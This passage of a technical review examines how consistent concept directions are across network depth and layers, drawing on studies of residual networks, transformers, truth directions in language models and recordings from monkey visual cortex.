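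The optimizer may have contributed to this. The networks were trained with AdamW, a variant of gradient descent that updates all weights by roughly similar amounts. The weights in the last setting start about 32 times as large as those in the first, so the same updates change them by a much smaller fraction. This is lazy training, so the result still fits the theory, but the effect might be stronger or weaker under plain gradient descent.

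This matters for the depth comparison because all its networks had the same starting scale (0.1). In a plain network, an equal variance per layer would give the deepest network by far the weakest starting signal. With residual connections, a block with small weights passes its input on nearly unchanged, so all four depths start with a reasonably strong signal. This start avoids extremely slow learning, but it resembles the pass-through start from the section on balance, for which the linear theory without a readout penalty predicts lower final scores.

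Yang and colleagues also tracked α during training in a network with two convolutional layers and two ordinary hidden layers. They measured it after each of 100 passes and averaged the results over five seeds. The targets had an α of 0.78. The network's α rose, fell back and levelled off well below 1.

The score may have levelled off without reaching its limit. The learning rate followed a cosine schedule that ended at 1% of its starting value, and it was below 4% throughout the last ten passes, which would flatten almost any curve. The depth comparison used the same kind of schedule, so a steady score at the end of those runs would not prove convergence either.

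### Transformers with equal numbers of parameters

Larger studies have varied depth while holding model size fixed, although they measured accuracy instead of angles. In *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*, Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023) built families of transformers with 41, 134 and 374 million parameters. Within each family, they made the feed-forward networks narrower as they added layers, to keep the total number of parameters the same. They trained every model on ordinary text, then on tasks where the test set combines familiar pieces in new ways. In one task, the model translates sentences into a formal notation, and a test sentence might use "hedgehog" as the object of a verb when the task's training sentences used it only as a subject.

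Deeper models generally did better, but accuracy stopped improving after four to six layers on this task and after two to four on two others. Nearly all of the gain on the translation task came from better handling of familiar words in new positions. Even the deepest of the largest models consistently failed on new sentence structures, such as clauses nested more deeply than in training.

Petty and colleagues also checked whether deeper models generalize better only because they are better language models. They took a version of each deeper model from when it predicted text as well as the fully trained shallow one, then trained it on the translation task. The deeper models still generalized better, up to about six layers. The same was true when they compared models with equal error on the familiar kind of sentence. Both checks used a single run per condition, so their results are less certain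 than the main one, but the residual-network experiment included no such checks.

The hedgehog test resembles probe transfer. If the difference between "hedgehog" and "cake" points in the same direction for subjects and objects, a readout trained to identify hedgehogs as subjects should also identify them as objects. But a transformer could also pass the test by copying the word from the sentence, which doesn't require parallel directions. The early saturation resembles the diminishing returns of the depth law, but many processes have diminishing returns. I think these results are evidence that depth helps with the kind of task for which consistent directions are useful, but not that it makes directions consistent.

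Matching parameter counts also causes a problem, because it makes the deeper models narrower. Petty and colleagues found that performance fell once the feed-forward network became narrower than its input vector. They suggest repeating one shared layer instead, which adds depth without adding parameters.

*Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) studies a transformer of this kind, which repeats a computation a variable number of times. The model's accuracy remained stable when it ran for more steps than it had ever used in training, but on a task about paths through a graph, accuracy collapsed for paths longer than eight links. This paper, too, measures accuracy, and it varies the depth of one trained model when the model is run, whereas the depth law compares networks trained at different depths.

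### When extra layers harm performance on new data

In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) trained linear probes on every layer of networks that classify small photographs into ten classes. Nearly all of the separation between classes happened in the early layers. The remaining layers, which they call the tunnel, mainly compressed the representations the early layers had produced. When they trained new probes to recognize ten classes from a different dataset, accuracy usually peaked just before the tunnel and fell inside it.

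Masarczyk and colleagues then varied the depth. In plain fully connected networks, the tunnel began at the fourth layer regardless of total depth, so adding layers only made it longer. Convolutional networks with 16 and 19 layers both needed about seven layers to separate the classes. In residual networks, the number rose with depth, from 13 layers in an 18-layer network to 20 in a 34-layer one. Results about plain networks may therefore not apply to residual ones, or the reverse.

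*What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* (Harun, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared convolutional networks with 11 and 17 layers in 48 matched pairs of experiments. On new datasets, probe accuracy at the second-to-last layer averaged 89% of the best layer's accuracy in the 11-layer networks and 69% in the 17-layer networks.

This measure compares each network with its own best layer, so a deeper network can score lower on it and still be more accurate near the end. Suppose a shallow network reaches 60% at its best layer and 54% near the end, while a deep one reaches 80% and 56%. The deep network keeps only 70% of its best accuracy, against 90% for the shallow one, despite being slightly more accurate near the end. Another of their measures avoids this problem by multiplying the accuracies on familiar and new data, after subtracting chance. It fell only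 from 0.28 to 0.25.

The harm also depends on the training data. Harun and colleagues found weaker tunnels with more classes, larger images, and random cropping and flipping. In eight widely used networks trained on a large collection of photographs, tunnels were absent or weak. Depth alone therefore doesn't seem to make later layers less useful.

In both studies, the researchers trained fresh probes on the new data, so they measured whether a linear probe can find the new classes at all, not how consistent the concept directions are. A network that kept only shape and colour, as two separate numbers, would have an α of 1 for both, but a new probe for texture would fail completely. So a network with a longer tunnel could also have a higher α for the concepts in the targets.

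### Depth when only the readout learns

The depth law applies only when the hidden layers learn. In *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) analyse networks with very wide hidden layers whose random weights stay fixed, so training changes only the readout. For inputs with two components, such as shape and colour, they prove that the output for a new combination is the sum of one value for each component. The network's depth can change these values, but the output is still their sum.

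Suppose the inputs are the two-number code for shape and colour, and the readout is trained to give 1 for squares and −1 for circles, using every class except blue circles. The correct output for a blue circle is −1. The wide-layer ReLU formula from the previous section gives −0.25 with one random hidden layer, −0.08 with two and 0.01 with three, while α falls from 0.47 to 0.35 to 0.28. Extra random layers therefore make the concept directions less consistent and generalization worse in this example, so a study that finds no benefit from depth may have used networks whose hidden layers barely changed during training.

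### A more decisive comparison

The most informative change to the residual-network experiment would be to vary the targets as well as the depth. Suppose the inputs have a score of 0.5, as in the earlier example of evenly coloured objects on white. Under the linear law, going from two hidden layers to eight raises the final score from 0.74 to 0.79 when ν_Y = 0.1, but lowers it from −0.05 to −0.24 when ν_Y = 2. Nonlinear units would change these numbers, but extra parameters, wider patches and less noise would not obviously make the effect of depth change sign with the targets. A reversal would therefore be much stronger evidence for the theory than another rise.

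Experiments should keep the number of tasks fixed while varying the targets' geometry, because changing the number of tasks along with the depth could easily hide the effect of depth. Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, found that the representation collapsed onto a single direction when the network learnt one task, and became abstract for all five underlying variables once it learnt at least five tasks.

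Parameters are easy to match in this design. Two blocks with 64 filters per convolution have exactly as many weights as eight blocks with 32. Because this changes the width, the experiment should also include networks of equal width, ideally including some whose blocks share weights. Using 1 × 1 filters in the added blocks would keep the patch size constant.

Researchers should train each network at a constant learning rate until α stops changing, and report the whole curve so that readers can also compare networks at equal error. At several layers, they should measure α before and after the ReLU on a large set of new pictures, along with the error of a probe trained on red objects and tested on blue ones. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) found that probes on the third-to-last layer did better on shifted data than probes on the second-to-last, which is the last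 hidden layer. Measuring only that layer could therefore mislead readers about which network has the more useful directions.

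## Changes from layer to layer in trained models and in the brain

In the linear theory, the abstraction score moves in equal steps on the arctanh scale from the inputs to the last hidden layer. Published measurements on trained networks show only a general increase. The score for shape rises from layer to layer in two kinds of image network, and the direction for truth in language models becomes more consistent towards the middle layers. The results from language models also give reason to doubt that the linear theory describes how this increase happens.

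### Image networks

Yang and colleagues measured α for shape after every block of the eight-block residual networks from their depth comparison. The average over 20 seeds rose from the first block to the last. α also rose across the 24 blocks of DINOv3, the pretrained image model from their GELU test. They present both results as graphs and report no test of whether the curves are straight on the arctanh scale.

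The residual networks could hardly settle that question. If the score rises from −0.33 (the earlier estimate for the raw pictures) to 0.52 (the linear prediction for eight blocks), a curve with equal steps on the arctanh scale and one with equal steps in α never differ by more than 0.03. The two scales are almost the same between −0.5 and 0.5, so a useful test needs a network whose scores come close to 1. The table shows three ways α could rise from 0 to 0.96 over 24 blocks.

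| Pattern | α after block 6 | Block 12 | Block 18 | Block 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal steps on the arctanh scale | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Equal steps in α | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Each block adds the same amount of signal | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

The last row shows a simple alternative for residual networks, where each block adds its output to a running total. The signal and the interaction both start with length 1, and each block adds 0.25 to the signal's length and leaves the interaction's length unchanged. The score rises in every row, so a rise alone is not evidence that the layers share the amplification equally.

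Part of a rise in the score may not require training. Wide ReLU layers with random weights move the score towards zero, whether it starts positive or negative, so if the pictures start with a negative score, an untrained network would show a rise too. Only the part of the rise above zero would then have to come from training. Measuring α in the same networks before training would show how large this effect is. Units in later blocks also respond to larger patches, which could contribute to the rise, as it could to the effect of depth.

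Meta trained DINOv3 without labels, and the preprint doesn't estimate the abstraction score of the model's training targets. The linear theory needs that score to predict whether α should rise or fall across layers, so the rise in α is only a weak test of the theory.

### Truth in plain and negated statements

In language models, the closest equivalent of the shape and colour design uses sentences such as "Paris is in France" (true), "Paris is in Australia" (false), "Paris is not in Australia" (true) and "Paris is not in France" (false). Truth is the concept, and whether the sentence contains "not" is the context. If truth has a single direction, "true minus false" points the same way for plain statements as for negated ones.

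Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, described a model's activity at the end of a statement as

a = μ + τ·t_G + τp·t_P

Here τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, p is 1 for plain statements and −1 for negated ones, and μ is the average for all statements of the same topic and kind. This is the same expansion as in the measurement section, in different notation. The "general truth direction" t_G is the signal mode, and the "polarity-sensitive truth direction" t_P is the interaction mode.

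They scored each direction by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement lies further along the direction than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that every false statement lies further along than every true one. In layer 12 of Llama 3 8B, t_G had an AUROC of 0.98 on plain and negated statements together. The AUROC of t_P was close to 1 for plain statements and close to 0 for negated ones. The researchers found a similar pair of directions in several other models, including Gemma and Mistral models.

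Bürger and colleagues chose layer 12 because true and false statements were furthest apart there relative to their scatter. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) repeated the measurement at all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%. By layer 16, t_G explained more than t_P, whose share was shrinking. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the earlier study measured the model in the middle of a transition.

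If these shares are proportional to the squared lengths of the two modes, α is about −0.58 at layer 7, zero at layer 12, and positive by layer 16. If arctanh α increases by the same amount at each layer, α would be 0.49 at layer 16, and t_G would explain 2.9 times as much variance there as t_P. Poulis and colleagues released their code and data, so other researchers could check this prediction fairly easily.

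The conversion to α is rough, since it assumes that t_G and t_P are perpendicular. About half of the truth-related variance at layer 7, and a third at layer 12, lay along neither direction. Bürger and colleagues removed both directions from the activity and found that true and false statements about cities were still separable. Individual topics therefore seem to have their own truth directions, so the α for one topic could differ from the α for the average of several.

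### Decodable before it is consistent

Many studies of layers identify only the first layer where a probe can detect a concept. Poulis and colleagues cite Jin and colleagues (2025) as finding that more complex concepts emerge in deeper layers, and their own results fit that pattern. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes separated true from false statements about cities almost perfectly from layer 4 on. Accuracy rose at much deeper layers for arithmetic and for statements that require counting more than two cities.

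But the probe for city statements that worked well at layer 4 had an AUROC of about 0 on negated statements from layer 4 to layer 10, meaning that it ranked almost every false statement above almost every true one. The direction did not work for negated statements until after those layers, so a graph of ordinary probe accuracy would make the model's truth direction look finished at layer 4, several layers too early.

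An AUROC near zero doesn't mean that the two truth directions are exactly opposite. In the notation of the earlier formula for probe error, true and false statements in the new context have average scores that differ by α‖u‖, and the scores scatter around each average with standard deviation σ. The difference between one true and one false score therefore has standard deviation √2·σ, which gives

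AUROC = Φ(α‖u‖ / (√2·σ))

If the classes are very well separated (‖u‖/σ = 10), even an α of −0.33 gives an AUROC of 0.01. The inverted probes show that α is negative in the early layers, but give little information about its magnitude.

In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) measured the cosine between the truth directions for plain and negated statements at layer 14 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. It was −0.415. The direction from plain statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new plain statements and 0.079 on negated ones.

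These two AUROCs suggest that the true cosine is more negative than the measured one. If both kinds of statement are equally well separated and equally scattered, the formula implies a cosine of about −0.68. The difference could come from sampling noise, which shrinks a measured cosine towards zero, or from a wider gap between true and false among negated statements. Even in this layer, the sum of the two truth directions separated true from false negated statements with an AUROC of 0.954, so the model's activity contained a usable signal mode. At the measured cosine, the interaction mode was about 2.4 times as strong as the signal mode.

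### Why the direction starts out reversed

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, saw the same sequence in LLaMA-2-13B when they plotted the two directions of greatest variation. In early layers, plain and negated statements about cities separated along opposite directions. The directions then became roughly perpendicular, and in later layers they aligned. Charts they published alongside the paper show the perpendicular stage at layer 12. The plots show only two of 5,120 dimensions, so they give the order of these changes but no values of α.

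Marks and Tegmark suggest that the model represents a feature other than truth that correlates positively with truth in plain statements and negatively in negated ones. This feature could be a close association between the two places, which is present in both the true statement "Paris is in France" and the false statement "Paris is not in France". It could also be how probable the text is. For statements about cities, the log probability assigned by LLaMA-2-70B had a correlation with truth of 0.85 in plain statements and −0.63 in negated ones.

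A network that has computed the association and detected the "not", but has not yet combined them, has the code (c, sc) from the measurement section, with an α of −1 for truth. The signal appears once a later layer combines the two. This would explain both the reversal and its disappearance.

It also means that the rise in α for truth comes with an equal fall for association. The arrow "associated minus unassociated" is the same as "true minus false" among plain statements and its reverse among negated ones. The score for association is therefore minus the score for truth, and if truth goes from −0.58 at layer 7 to 0 at layer 12, association goes from 0.58 to 0. Likewise, the score for the exclusive-or grouping of shapes and colours, with colour as the context, is always minus the score for shape. Later layers can't make every direction more consistent, so anyone who claims that they are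 more abstract has to specify for which concepts.

The linear theory doesn't explain where the truth signal comes from, because a linear network can only amplify modes that its inputs already contain. The researchers read the activity at the full stop, which has the same input vector in every sentence, so neither mode exists at that position before the first block. Vicidomini used this as a check and got an AUROC of exactly 0.5 there.

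Adding up the vectors of all the words in the sentence would not help either, because the average sum is the same for true and false sentences if every city and every country appears equally often in both. The model has to compute the association from a pair of words and then combine it with "not", and both steps are nonlinear. The wide ReLU layer that raised the score of (c, sc) from −1 to −0.47 is a simple example of the second step. So the rise probably has a different cause from the similar one in the linear layer law.

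### Using the consistent part

Averaging the plain arrow and the negated one cancels the interaction and gives a truth direction for both kinds of statement. Marks and Tegmark tested such directions by adding them to the activity for false statements about Spanish translations. A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model labels the false statements as true as confidently as it does true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, the direction from plain statements about cities scored 0.77, and the direction from plain and negated statements together scored 0.85. In LLaMA-2-70B, the scores were 0.58 and 0.81.

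The same method failed with number comparisons in the smaller model, LLaMA-2-13B. A direction from "x is larger than y" statements scored 0.71, but adding "x is smaller than y" statements cut the score to 0.26. Marks and Tegmark call this result surprising, but the geometry may explain it. In this model, true and false statements separate along opposite directions for the two kinds of comparison, so averaging the arrows gives a short arrow and a weak push. In LLaMA-2-70B they separate along a common direction, and the score hardly changed (0.67 and 0.66).

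The comparison between LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B can't show whether depth causes the better agreement in the larger model. LLaMA-2-70B has twice as many layers, but it is also wider and has more than five times as many weights.

A truth direction that is consistent across negation may not be consistent across other contexts. Poulis and colleagues compared truth directions from bare statements with directions from prompts that first ask "Is the following correct?" and end with "Answer:". For simple facts, the two directions became almost perpendicular. Rewording the question barely changed the direction. Keeping the question but leaving out "Answer" gave a direction close to the one from bare statements, so the question alone did not cause the change. A direction could therefore have an α near 1 for plain and negated statements and still fail when a user asks the model whether those statements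 are correct.

### Peaks in the middle

In a balanced linear network, α moves steadily from the inputs' score to the last hidden layer's, so it can't peak in the middle. This also holds for unequal layers if each layer starts with the same gain for the signal as for the interaction. The squared gains in layer j are then c_j + H_S for the signal and c_j + H_SC for the interaction. Since H_S and H_SC are the same in every layer, the same gain is always larger, and every layer changes α in the same direction.

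In language models, however, the middle layers are often the most useful. *Layer by Layer* (2025) compares all the layers of three models on MTEB, a collection of tests for numerical representations of text. In nearly every task some intermediate layer did better than the final one, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often near the middle. The paper attributes this to intermediate layers keeping enough information while discarding low-level noise.

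Comparing the final layer with the best of many other layers favours the other layers, because the best of many noisy scores is high partly by chance. In Vicidomini's data, picking the best of 29 layers raised the average AUROC to 0.59 even when the true and false labels were random. That could explain some of the smaller gains on MTEB, though probably not a gain of 16%.

These gains don't contradict the linear law, because a representation can serve a task well with a low α. More relevant evidence comes from multilingual models. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes an analysis in which correlations between languages rose until about three quarters of the way through the model and then fell. The paper suggests that the first and last layers deal with a particular language and the layers between them with concepts. If language is the context, this pattern seems closer to a rise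 and fall in α, although a correlation between representations is not the cosine between two concept directions.

One possible explanation, which none of these studies tests, is that the last layers prepare the next word. In the earlier example with "is", "are", "was" and "were", the targets had an α of 0 for grammatical number. A model might first build a consistent direction for number, since many later computations could use it, and then convert it into a separate direction for each word. The score would then rise through the early layers and fall near the end. The linear theory doesn't allow this, but a nonlinear network could do it.

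Researchers could test the idea by choosing concepts according to their effect on the next word. If the last layers turn towards the targets, α should fall more for concepts that make different words more likely in different contexts, such as grammatical number in the present and past tense, than for concepts that make the same words more likely in both contexts. The rise in later layers that Shafran and Geva measured doesn't count against the conjecture, because they defined each direction by its effect on one fixed set of output words.

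Vicidomini reports a more direct kind of interference. Across 14 models, at the layer where the truth direction was easiest to read, the attention step contributed more to it than the feed-forward step did. One block later, the feed-forward step opposed it. Removing the feed-forward output along this direction made truth easier to read again in 17 of 18 tests, while removing a random direction had no effect. This experiment tested how well one direction separates true from false, so α may not change in the same way.

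### Two areas of the monkey brain

Yang and colleagues also compared two areas of monkey visual cortex as if they were layers of a network. Visual information reaches area V4 before it reaches the inferior temporal cortex (IT). The researchers expected areas closer to behaviour and to learning signals to be more abstract, and tested this on public recordings from two monkeys that had viewed pictures of objects.

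The study uses four categories that form a two-by-two design: animals (natural, with limbs), fruits (natural, without limbs), tables (artificial, with limbs) and boats (artificial, without limbs). The score for limbs is the cosine between "table minus boat" and "animal minus fruit", and the score for naturalness is the cosine between "fruit minus boat" and "animal minus table".

The data contain 88 recording sites in V4 and 168 in IT. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers drew 88 of the IT sites at random in each of 500 resamples, and redrew the objects and pictures as well. The score was higher in IT by 0.676 for limbs and by 0.682 for naturalness, and both 95% intervals excluded zero. Probes trained in one context and tested in the other gave the same ordering:

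| Concept | Transfer accuracy in V4 | Transfer accuracy in IT |
|---|---|---|
| limbs | 0.371 | 0.599 |
| naturalness | 0.389 | 0.655 |

The accuracies in V4 are below the chance level of 0.5, so the directions there tend to reverse between contexts. The accuracies and gaps, combined with the formula for probe error, give rough estimates of the scores. If the categories are equally well separated in both areas, α for limbs is about −0.38 in V4 and 0.29 in IT, and for naturalness it is about −0.28 in V4 and 0.40 in IT. If IT separates the categories better, all four scores are lower. Much of the difference between the areas therefore comes from a reversal in V4, and the directions in IT are still far from parallel.

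The two concepts share one interaction mode, the difference between boats and animals on one side and tables and fruits on the other, so they are not independent evidence. With the scores above, the interaction ratio falls about fourfold from V4 to IT for both concepts. A single change could produce both results if V4 responds strongly to some visual property that boats share with animals and IT responds to it less. When this odd grouping is treated as the concept and limbs as the context, α is exactly the negative of the naturalness score, so it is 0.682 lower in IT than in V4.

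One monkey supplied 70 of the 88 V4 sites, and the other supplied 110 of the 168 IT sites, so a difference between areas could partly be a difference between monkeys. Yang and colleagues checked this by analyzing the first monkey alone and found an even larger gap between the areas. The second monkey had only 18 V4 sites, and its results showed a gap in the same direction but were noisier.

Yang and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that IT is more factorized than V4, and they expect a fully factorized representation to be highly abstract.

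Two areas are enough to show a difference, but testing for equal steps would take at least three. The intervals also don't account for uncertainty from the choice of categories, because every resample used the same four. The recordings include other categories, so researchers could repeat the analysis with other two-by-two designs, ideally ones chosen before looking at the neural data.
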